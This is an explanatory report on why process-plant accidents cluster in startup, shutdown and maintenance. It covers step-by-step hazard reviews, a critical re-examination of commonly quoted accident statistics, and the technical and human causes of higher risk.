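# Process accidents during startup, shutdown and maintenance, and what hazard reviews missed

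## What are non-routine operations and step-by-step reviews?

A continuous process plant, such as an oil refinery or a large chemical works, runs for months or years at a time while operators and automatic controls hold temperatures, pressures and levels nearly constant. Non-routine operation is everything else, including starting the plant, stopping it, maintaining it, switching between pieces of equipment, and other occasional activities. A typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than a tenth of its time this way, according to Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, yet half or more of process safety incidents happen then. The best-known case is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, during the startup of one unit. Companies use hazard reviews to try to find such dangers beforehand, and which dangers a team can find depends largely on how it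 conducts the review.

### The operating modes of a simple plant

In a simple example, a pump feeds liquid into a closed steel vessel, a steam coil heats it, and the hot product leaves through an outlet. A relief valve on top opens automatically if the pressure climbs too high. In normal operation, as much liquid leaves as enters, so the level hardly changes and the operator mostly watches.

A startup is a planned series of steps that takes a process from rest to normal operation, and a shutdown is the reverse, according to *Safety Digest*, a summary of accidents from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates them. To start a steam-heated vessel, for example, an operator closes the outlet, runs in feed up to the working level, gradually lets steam into the coil, and opens the outlet once the liquid is hot. Along the way, the vessel passes through conditions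 that never occur in normal running, such as being full but cold, or hot with the outlet shut. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, therefore asks that operating instructions explain how startup differs from normal running, including how to raise the temperature.

A turnaround is a scheduled shutdown for inspection, testing, repair and modification. For example, a crew might empty and open a vessel, check it for corrosion and fit a new steam coil. Plant workers also call a turnaround an "outage" or a "shutdown", according to *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. "Shutdown" can therefore mean either the act of stopping or the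 weeks of work that follow. California's state rule, the Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, defines "turnaround" more narrowly. It excludes emergency stops and the regular servicing of single items, even when an item has to stop for servicing.

Some maintenance, which engineers call online maintenance, happens while the plant runs. If the strainer in the vessel's feed line clogs, for example, a crew may close the valves on either side of it, then open and clean it while the rest of the plant is still hot and under pressure. During this work, only a closed valve or two separates the crew from the process.

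Equipment on standby is not running but should be ready to run. CCPS gives the emergency diesel generator as its example; in the simple plant, it could be a second vessel, filled and warm, with its valves shut. That vessel still holds liquid and heat can still reach it, though it is easy to mistake for one that is off, so the CSB tells operators to keep monitoring pressure and temperature in such equipment. The CSB reported that in 2013, at the Williams Olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, a heat exchanger that supplied heat to a distillation column ruptured from overpressure while isolated from its relief device, killing two employees. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records that the agency then asked the American Petroleum Institute to define "standby" and "out-of-service" and to specify the pressure relief that equipment needs in each state.

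Equipment switching, such as changing from the vessel's main feed pump to its spare, involves a small shutdown and a small startup at the same time, in a plant that keeps producing. Chemical Processing classifies starting and stopping major equipment as non-routine, along with running while a major pump or compressor is out of service. It distinguishes these planned activities from unplanned "abnormal" ones, such as a runaway reaction, and calls both transient operations. Other writers use "transient" only when a plant is moving from one state to another.

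### What a hazard review is for

A process hazard analysis, or PHA, is a formal team study of what could go wrong in a process and which safeguards protect against it. US law has required one since the 1990s for plants that hold large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals. The federal rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the analysis to "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards involved in the process". The team must include someone who knows the specific process and someone who knows the review method, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years.

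The California rule defines a safeguard as a device, system or action that interrupts the chain of events leading to an accident or limits the harm. It may be passive, like a wall around a tank to hold a spill, or active, like a switch that stops the feed pump when the level gets too high. It may also be procedural, like an instruction to confirm the level in the simple vessel before opening the steam.

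California's rule explicitly requires the process hazard analysis (PHA) to cover all modes of operation, including startup and shutdown. The federal rule requires written operating steps for startup, shutdown and temporary operations, but its paragraph on hazard analysis refers only to "the hazards of the process". Bridges and Marshall (2016), in *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*, argue that this already includes every mode, since the wording doesn't limit the duty to normal running. Neither is a neutral reader, since Bridges leads such reviews for a living and Marshall worked at OSHA, but the text does support them. OSHA also says in its guidance, which is not binding, that a PHA looks at both "routine and nonroutine" human actions.

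### Two forms of HAZOP

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is one of the methods the federal rule accepts. A multidisciplinary team meets several times and uses short prompts, called guide words, to imagine departures from what the designers intended. The team can work through either the equipment or a procedure.

In the equipment-based review, the team divides the plant into sections, called nodes, and states what each one should be doing. It then combines a guide word with a physical quantity to form a deviation. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, a set of university teaching slides, give the example of "no" and "flow". For the vessel's feed line, "no flow" leads the team to look for causes such as a blockage, a burst pipe or a valve shut by mistake. The team records the consequences, the existing safeguards and any further action needed, then moves on to "more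 flow", and later to the vessel's level, pressure and temperature.

Whether a condition counts as a deviation depends on what the team takes the intended state to be. If it is steady running, a low level in the vessel is a deviation and the team will discuss it. During startup, the vessel begins with a low level, and the hazard is steam entering the coil before the liquid has covered it. Haugen and Rausand say that a team should consider startup, shutdown and other modes at every node. Bridges and Marshall argue that adding a prompt such as "deviations during startup" catches only a fraction of the possible accidents, because the team is thinking about continuous running.

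In the step-by-step review, the team works from the written procedure instead of the drawing. It first establishes what state the plant is in at the start of Step 1. It then splits each written step into single actions, since one numbered line may contain three or five, and states what each action should achieve before applying guide words to it. Bridges and Marshall want at least two operators in the room, one senior and one junior, and they don't accept "operator error" as a cause. The team must ask why someone would make that mistake, which might be because a valve is badly labelled or a worker has two jobs to do at once. They say the technique suits any procedure, "even a computer program".

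Their full set has seven guide words, or eight with the optional "missing". The examples in the right-hand column apply them to one step in starting the simple vessel, "open the steam valve and warm the liquid slowly".

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing (optional) | The procedure lacks a step or precaution that should come before this one | No line tells the operator to fill the vessel first |
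| Skip | Nobody does the step | The steam valve stays shut |
| Part of | Someone does only some of a step that has several near-simultaneous actions | The coil has two steam valves and the operator opens one |
| More | Too much, or too fast | The liquid heats too quickly |
| Less | Too little, or too slowly | The liquid never reaches working temperature |
| Out of sequence | The step comes too early | Steam enters before the feed |
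| As well as | Something else happens in addition to the correct step | The operator also opens the outlet, to save time |
| Other than (or reverse) | Someone operates the wrong device, or the right one in the wrong way | The operator opens a neighbouring valve |

"Other than" always brings a "skip" with it: whoever opened the wrong valve has also left the right one shut.

For less hazardous or simpler procedures the same authors use a shorter pair, which CCPS lists in its glossary as "Two Guide Word Analysis":

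- **Step not performed:** someone leaves out all or part of the step, perhaps because the procedure never mentioned it.
- **Step performed wrong:** someone means to do the step but does too much or too little, works the wrong device, or gets the order wrong.

### Asking what happens if nobody follows the procedure

Plants have long reviewed their procedures to check that the text is accurate and complete. Bridges and Marshall insist that a hazard review has a different purpose. Reviewers take the procedure as given and ask what accident could follow if someone departs from it, and whether enough safeguards would remain. Bridges and Marshall put the chance of a worker making a mistake in following a procedure at more than 1 in 100, so over enough repetitions somebody will skip a step or do it wrong, even if the procedure is written perfectly.

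Job safety analysis, a common exercise, looks for ordinary injuries such as burns and falls, so it can miss process hazards. For example, opening a steam valve before a feed valve may be safe for the person turning the handle, but it may also overheat the reactor and set off a decomposition that speeds up as it releases heat.

Accuracy still matters, because a team can't usefully imagine departures from a procedure that nobody could follow. Bridges and Marshall say the plant should rewrite a procedure that is less than about 90 per cent accurate before reviewing it.

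### One step, worked through

Bridges and Marshall give an example from a refinery's alkylation unit, which combines olefins and other small hydrocarbon molecules into a petrol ingredient. The unit in the example uses hydrofluoric acid as the catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water carries away, and the procedure covers what to do if the cooling water fails. In step 2, operators "block in" (isolate by closing valves) the olefin feed to each of two reactors at the flow control valves. The table restates the review of that step in plainer words.

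| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step not performed | Control room and field operators misunderstand each other and one reactor keeps its feed; or a control valve sticks open or leaks | Olefin flows into a reactor that has lost its cooling: possible runaway reaction, rising level, high pressure | Temperature, pressure and level alarms; a separate high-level switch; a flow reading; the sound of liquid passing the valve | – |
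| Step not performed | The operator leaves a bypass valve open, because the procedure doesn't mention it; or the bypass leaks | As above | As above, though the flow reading would probably miss a small flow; training to check bypasses | – |
| Step not performed | The operator doesn't command the control valve shut from the control room, because the text says "block in" and not "close" | The valve may open fully at restart: too much feed, poor product, possibly a runaway reaction | Training to command the valve shut before asking the field operator to block it in | Adopt rules for writing procedures, including common terms |
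| Step performed wrong | The operator shuts the feed valves before stopping the pump, because the procedure lists the steps in that order | The pump pushes against closed valves; its seal may fail and leak, with a small fire | Step 3 says to stop the pump; in practice operators usually do Step 3 first | Move Step 3 ahead of Step 2 |
| Step performed wrong | The field operator closes the valves on both sides of the control valve | Trapped liquid expands as it warms and may damage the valve | Training to close only one | – |

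The original worksheet had already linked the runaway reaction to entries for "high reaction rate" and "high level" in the reactors, the kind of deviation that an equipment-based review examines. Reviewing the step revealed more ways the reaction could happen, including through an unlisted bypass valve and a poor choice of verb.

The pump entry is unusual because its second safeguard is that experienced operators ignore the written order of steps. A newcomer who followed the procedure exactly would damage the pump, and an auditor who checked only whether operators followed the procedure would have marked down the people protecting it. Both recommendations change the text, not the hardware, so a review that asks about departures from a procedure can still end by correcting the procedure. Neither recommendation explicitly adds the missing bypass check, presumably because the team thought the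 alarms and training were sufficient.

### Reviewing changes and restarts

Management of change, one of two further checks on non-routine work, requires someone to review a change for its effect on safety, and authorise it, before anyone makes it. The federal rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, and exempts only replacements that meet the original design specification. California also includes changes to the organisation. Temporary changes are covered too, and according to OSHA's guidance they have caused a number of catastrophes.

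A pre-startup safety review checks, before hazardous material enters the process, that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place and the operators are trained. Federal law requires it only for new facilities and significant modifications. If a crew drains a vessel, cleans it and closes it up again unchanged, the law does not require a review, even though someone may have left a valve in the wrong position. AIChE's *Introduction to Operational Readiness* therefore recommends a wider review before every restart, however short the shutdown, to check valve positions, leaks and isolation from neighbouring equipment that is not yet ready to start.

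## What share of major accidents happens outside normal running?

One claim is that half or more of incidents happen during the less than a tenth of the time that plants spend outside normal running. Others put the share of accidents in these periods as high as 75 per cent or as low as 25, and the danger per hour at five to fifty times that of steady production. Most people who quote these figures took them from someone else, and some of the figures changed as they were repeated. They rest on only a handful of actual counts. Those counts disagree less than they seem to, because much of the difference comes from how each analyst defined normal running.

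### From a share to a rate

A share of accidents doesn't measure danger until someone sets it against a share of time. Let s be the share of accidents that happen outside normal running and t the share of time that plants spend there. The ratio of the two accident rates is then:

(s / t) ÷ ((1 − s) / (1 − t))

The left-hand part is the accident rate outside normal running, and the right-hand part is the rate during it. If half of accidents happen outside normal running, which takes up a tenth of the time, then s is 0.5 and t is 0.1, which gives 5 ÷ 0.56, or 9. An accident is then nine times as likely in an hour outside normal running as in an hour of steady production.

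The result depends as much on t as on s, although t is less reliable because analysts usually estimate the time but count the accidents. If plants spend 5 per cent of their time outside normal running instead of 10, the same accidents give a ratio of 19.

### Where "half of all incidents" comes from

Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, two process safety engineers at ExxonMobil Chemical, gave the "50+%" figure in their 2010 article for Chemical Processing. They credit three 1998 papers by I. M. Duguid, a consultant, on past incidents in the oil, chemical and petrochemical industries. Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, describes the wider project as 15 years of work and a database of 1,000 items, so the figure is based on a large count. The "less than 10%" of time has weaker support. It describes a "typical" facility, and a database of incidents is unlikely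 to show how many hours plants ran without one.

The definition of transient operations matters more, because Ostrowski and Keim include abnormal events as well as planned work. One of their examples is "a loss-of-containment event", which describes most process accidents. A category that includes upsets and releases will contain many accidents almost by definition, so the half of accidents that falls into it is not the share that happens during startup, shutdown and maintenance.

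Later writers dropped that qualification. The CSB's safety digest attributes the 50 per cent to "startups, shutdowns, and other events that infrequently occur", and calls the article a study of incidents in the refining industry. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) repeated that description. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'* described the article as a study "led by ExxonMobil" that had shown the result. The article was an introduction by ExxonMobil's engineers to their review method, and it opened with the 50 per cent figure, which they took from another source.

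### Five times, or ten

According to the same CSB digest, process safety incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operations. This is the best-known rate, and the CSB had already used it in its report on Texas City, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). A footnote there traces it to a 1995 CCPS guideline, and from there to a list of large property losses that the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan published in 1992. The figure is therefore more than thirty years old and rests on expensive damage, not on incidents in general. A list of losses also doesn't contain the hours that plants spent starting up, so those must have come from another source, and neither CSB document gives them.

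Both documents also cite CCPS as saying that most incidents happen during startup, even though startup is a small part of a plant's life. The claim that it is most incidents is almost certainly wrong, although the rate may well be right. If startup is five times as dangerous per hour as normal running, it can account for half of all incidents only if plants spend a sixth of their time, or two months a year, starting up. Perhaps "five times more often" instead means five incidents in startup for every one in normal running. Startup would then account for more than 80 per cent of incidents in the two modes together, a far larger share than in any of the counts that give a number for startup incidents.

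In 1996, Amoco's director of refining process safety circulated an analysis of 15 years of company data, which concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than during normal operation. Amoco merged with BP in 1999, and the Texas City refinery still used Amoco's safety policies after the merger. This is the right kind of evidence, because a company can know both its incidents and its hours of startup, and Amoco wrote the memo to inform its own staff, not to sell anything. But the CSB reports only the conclusion, without the number of incidents or the point at which Amoco considered a startup finished.

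The CSB's *After Katrina* (2005) reported that three of the 38 significant incidents the agency had investigated since 1998, or 8 per cent, occurred during the startup of continuous processes. Those three killed 22 people. The report also mentions accidents during batch startups and maintenance but doesn't count them, so 8 per cent is a minimum for non-routine operation as a whole. If startup takes between 1 and 2 per cent of a plant's time, which is a guess, significant incidents were about four to eight times as frequent per hour during startup as at other times. This estimate is rough, since one accident more or fewer would change it by about a third.

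### Bridges's 47 accidents

The highest rate in common use, "30 to 50 times", comes from William Bridges, the consultant who leads step-by-step reviews. Unlike most people who quote a figure, he published the accidents behind it. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, list 47 accidents from 1987 to 2010 with the operating mode of each, and count 31 (66 per cent) as non-routine.

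Five years later Bridges and Marshall gave the figure for the same 47 accidents as 69 per cent. No whole number of accidents out of 47 produces that, since 32 would be 68 per cent and 33 would be 70. The description of the list also changed, from a "random selection" of major accidents in 2011 to the 47 largest in 2016. It can't be the 47 largest, because it includes a 2003 fire that injured one person and a 2008 acid release that injured nobody. It doesn't look random either. 41 of the 47 happened in the United States, Britain or British waters, so it looks like a list of accidents that an American specialist would have heard of.

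Lists of famous accidents probably overstate the share that happens outside normal running. Maintenance and startup bring extra people close to the equipment, so an accident then is more likely to kill, and people remember fatal accidents. Lists of expensive losses have a similar weakness. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising*, which covers an older list of 150 large losses, information is easier to get in some parts of the world than in others.

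The classification seems fair, and in two cases it weakens Bridges's argument. The table lists the 2002 explosion at First Chemical in Mississippi under normal operation. The CSB includes it among its startup and shutdown cases because the column had stood idle for five weeks while steam leaked into its heating system. The table also lists as normal a 2004 refinery accident that happened during a switch between pumps. Most other writers would call both accidents non-routine, which would raise the non-routine share to 33 of 47, or 70 per cent.

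The larger problem is the estimate of time spent outside normal running. Bridges and his co-authors reason that continuous plants are shut down for 5 per cent of the year or less. With s at 0.69 and t at 0.05, the formula gives about 42, in the middle of their range. But eight of the 31 non-routine accidents happened during online maintenance, when the plant was running. The calculation counts those accidents as non-routine but leaves the hours of online maintenance out of non-routine time. If the eight are instead counted under normal running, where their hours already are, 23 non-routine accidents remain and the ratio falls to 18. Several other entries are batch plants, which start and stop routinely, so the 5 per cent figure means little for them.

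Bridges also cites a 1989 paper by B. Rasmussen for a share of 60 to 75 per cent between 1970 and 1989, and a poll of more than 50 clients, who said 70 per cent of their moderate and major accidents happened in non-routine modes. The clients are not a neutral sample, because they hired a firm that specialises in non-routine hazards.

Commercial interest is common in this part of the literature. AIChE's *PHA/HAZOP of Procedures*, an advertisement for a training course on the method, cites "industry data" that put 45 per cent of major accidents in startup and another 30 per cent in shutdown and online maintenance. In Bridges and Clark's table, only 13 of the 47 accidents, or 28 per cent, happened during startup. An interest in selling reviews doesn't make a figure wrong, and to Bridges's credit, anyone can recount the table. But the reported share of accidents outside normal running rose from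 66 per cent to 69 and then to 75 as people restated it, with no new accidents to support the two later figures.

### One hundred insured losses

The most useful count comes from insurers. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the underwriting firms at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, announced an analysis of 100 losses of more than $50 million each in *Onshore energy report calls for improved risk surveys to reduce major losses* (2016). The two risk engineers who did the analysis, Jarvis and Goddard, explain their method in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (2017). They included fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015, but excluded natural catastrophes and losses without enough information to establish a cause.

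Jarvis and Goddard then divided the losses into two groups. In 43 cases, the cause was failure of the pipe, vessel, joint or seal containing the process, mostly through corrosion. The other 57 had other causes. They give the operating modes for each group separately, as percentages. The totals below come from converting those percentages into numbers of losses and adding the two groups together.

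| Operating mode | Mechanical failures | Other losses | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Non-routine or infrequent | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Abnormal or unplanned | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

People usually quote only the right-hand group from this study. Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, reports that 57 per cent of losses were "operations-related" and that more than 90 per cent of these occurred in transient operations (63 per cent) or maintenance. The figures are correct, but the 90 and 63 per cent are shares of the 57 losses in that group, not of all 100. The 63 per cent is the group's 36 non-routine and abnormal losses. "Operations-related" is Clarke's label. Jarvis and Goddard called the group "non-mechanical integrity failure", which means only that the losses were not mechanical integrity failures.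 Clarke also writes that transient operations account for "the vast percentage of losses", but they account for 47 of the 100.

Clarke's review covers 140 losses up to 2021, but the percentages in its text are still those of the 2016 analysis, so they don't show whether the 40 added losses would change the shares.

The share of major accidents that happens outside normal running should be calculated with mechanical failures included. A pipe that has corroded for ten years may burst on any day, and plants run normally on most days. Setting these failures aside is reasonable when the question is how well plants control their operations. The last column is therefore the relevant one here, and it puts 64 of 100 losses outside normal running. Seventeen of these began with an upset, such as a power failure or a blockage, rather than with planned work. Without them, maintenance and infrequent operations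 account for 47. The total for transient operations is also 47, but it includes upsets and leaves out maintenance.

Transient operations in this sense are close to what Ostrowski and Keim meant, so the insurers' 47 per cent, which comes from a different set of accidents, roughly confirms the "50+%".

Of the 30 non-routine losses, 19 happened during startup, nine during equipment switching, two during other activities and none during planned shutdown. The phrase "startup and shutdown" therefore groups the most dangerous planned operation in the sample with one that produced no major loss in twenty years. If we again assume that startup takes 1 to 2 per cent of the time, its 19 losses out of 100 make it between 11 and 23 times as dangerous per hour as everything else. That is above Amoco's figure of ten, although Jarvis and Goddard also count the startup of single pieces of equipment, which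 happens more often than the startup of a whole unit.

Insurers select accidents by financial loss. Their threshold includes lost production, so a fire that closes a large refinery for months qualifies, but one that kills several people at a small works may not. Jarvis and Goddard acknowledge this and add that theirs is not a detailed statistical analysis. Some classifications also depend on judgement. Jarvis and Goddard describe the 1988 fire on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people, as a failure to isolate equipment during maintenance, whereas Bridges and Clark classify it as a startup accident.

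### A count that seems to contradict the others

*Reckless Operation and Maintenance in the Process Industry* (2022), a conference study of 100 significant incidents in seven industries, appears to contradict all this. It places 75 per cent of the incidents in routine operation and 22 per cent in maintenance. If everything except routine operation counts as non-routine, s is 0.25, and with t at 0.1 the ratio is only 3.

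The study sorted its incidents by phase in the life of the plant, from commissioning through operation and maintenance to decommissioning, with no separate category for startups. According to the abstract, most maintenance incidents took place during shutdown and startup, so the 22 per cent includes at least some startup incidents. Incidents during a startup after a power cut, or during a switch from one pump to another, would most naturally fall under "operation", though the abstract doesn't specify this.

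Of the insurers' hundred losses, 64 fell outside normal running. But if they were sorted as in the 2022 study, with maintenance in one category and everything else under operation, 83 per cent would count as operation and 17 per cent as maintenance. That split is more lopsided than the one the study found, so the difference in sorting could account for the whole disagreement. It may not, because the study's abstract does use the word "routine", and the study covers more industries and chooses its incidents differently. It also counts deaths and injuries, which earlier insurers' studies ignored, according to its summary. Still, the 2022 study is weak evidence that steady running produces three-quarters of major accidents.

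### Hours and startups

The table applies the formula to each share of accidents under three assumptions about time. The 20 per cent column allows for time spent on online maintenance, so that it can be compared with accident shares that include this work.

| Count | Share outside normal running | Ratio if t is 5% | Ratio if t is 10% | Ratio if t is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reckless Operation and Maintenance in the Process Industry* | 25% | 6 | 3 | 1.3 |
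| Jarvis and Goddard, without upsets | 47% | 17 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Chemical Processing | 50% | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| Jarvis and Goddard, with upsets | 64% | 34 | 16 | 7 |
| Bridges and Marshall | 69% | 42 | 20 | 9 |

The answer changes about as much across a row as down a column. Choosing a short time produces a large number, and 5 per cent is short for any count that includes maintenance.

The hourly accident rate for startup alone also depends on how a plant defines the end of startup. One plant may consider it over when the feed is in and the furnace is lit, while another may wait until the product meets its specification several days later, so the same accidents would produce very different rates.

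Counting risk per startup avoids the difficulty. The insurers' sample had 19 losses during startup and 36 in normal running. If the plants started up once a year on average, each startup carried about half as much risk as a year of normal running. If they started up once every four years, each startup carried about as much risk as two years of normal running. The hourly rate is more useful for deciding how many experienced people should be present during a startup. The risk per startup matters more to a manager deciding whether to stop a plant for a repair that could wait, since the plant would then have to be started again.

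Neither measure counts startups that went wrong without causing harm, as earlier ones did at Texas City. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* reports that operators there started the same tower 16 times between 2000 and the explosion. In 13 of those startups the liquid level was too high, and in eight the pressure reached at least twice its normal level.

The evidence suggests that about half to two-thirds of large fires and explosions at refineries and petrochemical plants happen outside normal running, depending mainly on whether upsets are counted. If plants spend 10 to 20 per cent of their time outside normal running, an hour of that time is roughly four to 17 times as dangerous as an hour of normal running. For startup alone, five to ten times is a reasonable estimate, though it may be too low for the costliest losses. Bridges's figure of 30 to 50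 times is possible only if the hours of online maintenance are left out.

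## Why are startup, shutdown and maintenance more dangerous?

A major accident usually requires something to go wrong and the safeguards against it to fail. Both are more likely when a plant isn't running steadily. If faults and mistakes became three times as frequent and safeguards three times as likely to fail, accidents would be nine times as frequent, which is within the five-to-ten-fold estimate for startup. We can't tell from the accident counts how much of the increase comes from each.

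### Safeguards that assume steady running

Operators have to switch off some automatic safeguards to start a plant. For example, a low-flow trip stops a pump when too little liquid passes through it. It would stop the pump at every start, because no liquid is moving yet. Operators therefore bypass the trip until the flow is steady, and meanwhile the pump has no automatic protection against running dry.

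Crews sometimes bypass more safeguards than they need to. Bridges and Marshall describe an explosion at Ashland Oil's refinery in Catlettsburg, Kentucky, which led to a safety citation after a 1993 inspection. A lead operator and two very inexperienced workers were lighting a furnace after a two-week turnaround. They bypassed safety shutdown features and didn't check that the firebox was free of gas. A large amount of fuel gas entered the firebox before they lit the pilot, and the explosion killed one employee.

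Other safeguards stay on but cover only the range of normal operation. A level gauge may measure only a band around the normal level, so operators can't tell how high the liquid is once it rises above that band. At Texas City, operators usually filled above the gauge's range during startup.

Operators can also overlook warning signs during a startup. In steady running, a rising level in one column often disturbs the next unit, whose operators will ask what is happening. During a startup, everyone expects neighbouring units to fluctuate, so operators are unlikely to ask about the same disturbance.

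In *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations*, Vaughen (2020) reviewed more than 50 incidents linked to startups and shutdowns. He attributed them to engineering controls and administrative controls, such as procedures, that didn't work as expected. People then made quick decisions without understanding the hazards well. A review of incidents can't show how often the same controls worked.

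### Conditions that production never reaches

Heating cold equipment is itself hazardous because metal expands as it warms, and different parts warm at different speeds. Bridges and Marshall describe a review team at an ammonia plant in the Gulf that asked for more detail in the procedure on how fast to raise the temperature. Heating too quickly could have damaged the vessels' stainless steel lining and eventually caused a vessel to fail.

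Maintenance also leaves behind substances that don't belong in the process. Air enters opened equipment and can form an explosive mixture with the first fuel that flows in. Water from cleaning collects at low points, and if hot oil reaches it, the water flashes to steam and expands more than a thousandfold.

Materials can change while a plant is idle, as they did at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. According to the US EPA's alert *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), a shutdown allowed a solid hydrate to form and plug a pipe carrying methyl mercaptan, a toxic liquid. After several days of troubleshooting, workers ran hot water over the pipe to clear it and opened valves to a vent line to relieve the pressure. When the plug began to dissolve, the liquid flowed into the vent line and escaped through open drains into a building, killing four employees.

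The heat exchanger that ruptured at Williams Olefins in 2013 was a spare. Operators started hot water flowing through it while the valves on its hydrocarbon side were still shut. The water vaporised hydrocarbon liquid that had entered earlier, and the shut valves trapped the vapour.

### Valves moved by hand, by people with little practice

When a plant is running steadily, the control system makes most of the adjustments. During a startup, operators walk through the plant opening and closing valves by hand, and the order matters. At the Phillips 66 refinery in Wood River, Illinois, in February 2019, operators opened the wrong valve while restarting a distilling unit after planned maintenance. According to EPA, hydrocarbons flowed into a heat exchanger that they should have bypassed, and about 50,000 pounds sprayed from an open pipe in eight minutes. The fire lasted about 50 minutes and injured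 a contractor.

Operators and procedures are often the main protection during startup, shutdown and maintenance, according to Chemical Processing, so the person who makes a mistake may also be the one who has to catch it. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, advise against relying on that person as a safeguard. Tiredness, overload or a faulty instruction may have caused the mistake, and the same cause may still be present when the person needs to correct it.

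Operators also get little practice at this work. If a unit runs for five years between turnarounds, and each startup step falls to whichever of four crews is on duty, an operator might perform a particular step once in 20 years. Unplanned shutdowns provide some extra practice, but reliable plants have fewer of them. Chemical Processing's engineers point out that better reliability and longer intervals between turnarounds leave operators less familiar with everything outside normal running. Retirements make this worse by removing the people who remember the last few startups.

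Starting up less often can still reduce the total risk, even if each startup becomes more dangerous. Doubling the interval between turnarounds halves the number of planned startups, so the total risk from them falls unless each one becomes more than twice as dangerous. Lost practice could have an effect that large. *Human Factors and their Optimization* (Bridges and Collazo-Ramos, 2012) estimates that operators fail to respond correctly to an alarm about 1 time in 10 if they drill the response once a year, and 1 time in 100 if they drill it weekly. But these estimates may not apply to startups, which are slower and usually have a written procedure.

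### Tired crews, handovers and extra people

The restart comes at the end of a turnaround, often after weeks of long shifts. Bridges and Collazo-Ramos report that excessive fatigue was a root cause in 40 per cent of the more than 2,000 incidents they reviewed. That figure doesn't show how much fatigue raises the risk, because they don't compare it with the share of incident-free work done by tired people.

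Estimates of how much fatigue increases errors differ widely. Bridges and Marshall say that working many extra hours in the two weeks before a restart can multiply errors by 10 or 20. The figure is much smaller in the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), a method that several industries use. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives an increase of a factor of 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep, compounding. At that rate, errors would rise tenfold only after nearly 13 days without sleep.

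The lower figure has better support because it draws on a large body of research into sleep loss. Bridges and Marshall's figure comes from the 2012 paper with Collazo-Ramos, which lists a multiplier of 20 for people who are unfit for duty. The table it appears in combines a nuclear-industry method with the consultancy's own data. But one missed night of sleep is a poor model for a crew in its fourth week of 12-hour shifts. A startup that lasts several days will also include some steps in the middle of the night, and Bell and Williams estimate that people make about 2.4 times as many errors at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m.

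The startup will also include several shift changes. In the simple vessel from earlier, the day crew might close the outlet and begin filling, then go home. If the night crew assumes that the vessel is already full, it may open the steam too early, even though both crews know the procedure. Bridges and Collazo-Ramos found miscommunication among the root causes of 70 per cent of the incidents they studied. Crews also hand over during steady running, but the plant is then in much the same state as the day before.

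An idle unit earns nothing, so managers and operators are under pressure to restart it quickly. Time pressure has one of the larger multipliers in HEART, at about 11, compared with about 1.4 for boredom, which is more likely in steady running.

Extra workers mainly make accidents more harmful. At Kuraray America's plant in Pasadena, Texas, in May 2018, 266 employees and contractors were on site as the plant prepared to restart after a turnaround. High pressure developed in a reactor during testing, and a relief valve released more than 2,000 pounds of ethylene into the air. The gas ignited, and 21 injured workers went to off-site medical facilities. Relief valves protect the vessel, so the people nearby needed a different safeguard.

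Extra people may also cause more mistakes, though there is little evidence for this. HEART multiplies the estimated probability of error by 1.2 for each unnecessary team member. Bell and Williams found only one relevant study from the past 30 years, in which learner drivers failed their test more often when another learner was in the car.

### How often do people make mistakes?

Bridges and Marshall put the rate of mistakes in following a procedure at more than 1 in 100. A rate of 1 in 100 is closer to a best case than an average. In the 2012 paper, it is the chance of a mistake on any one step of a routine task, done daily or weekly, with excellent control of fatigue, training, labelling and similar factors. Bridges and Collazo-Ramos add that most sites believe they could achieve this rate but haven't yet. The worst rate they have seen is 1 in 5, which they also consider about right for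 the Texas City unit on the day of the explosion.

Bridges and Marshall say that the chance of error can rise to 1 in 10 per task when people are tired, rushed and out of practice, but they define a task as 1 to 10 steps. If the chance of error is 1 in 100 per step, a ten-step task has a 9.6 per cent chance of containing a mistake even without fatigue or hurry. Part of the apparent tenfold rise may therefore come from counting errors per task instead of per step.

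HEART starts with a basic probability of error for each type of task. It is 0.003 for moving a system to a new state by following a procedure, with some checking. An analyst then multiplies this probability for each condition that makes errors more likely. Unfamiliarity with the task has a maximum multiplier of about 17, which would raise the probability to 0.051, or about 1 in 20. If the analyst judges the task to be only half unfamiliar, the multiplier is 9 and the probability is 0.027. Both results fall between Bridges's figures of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

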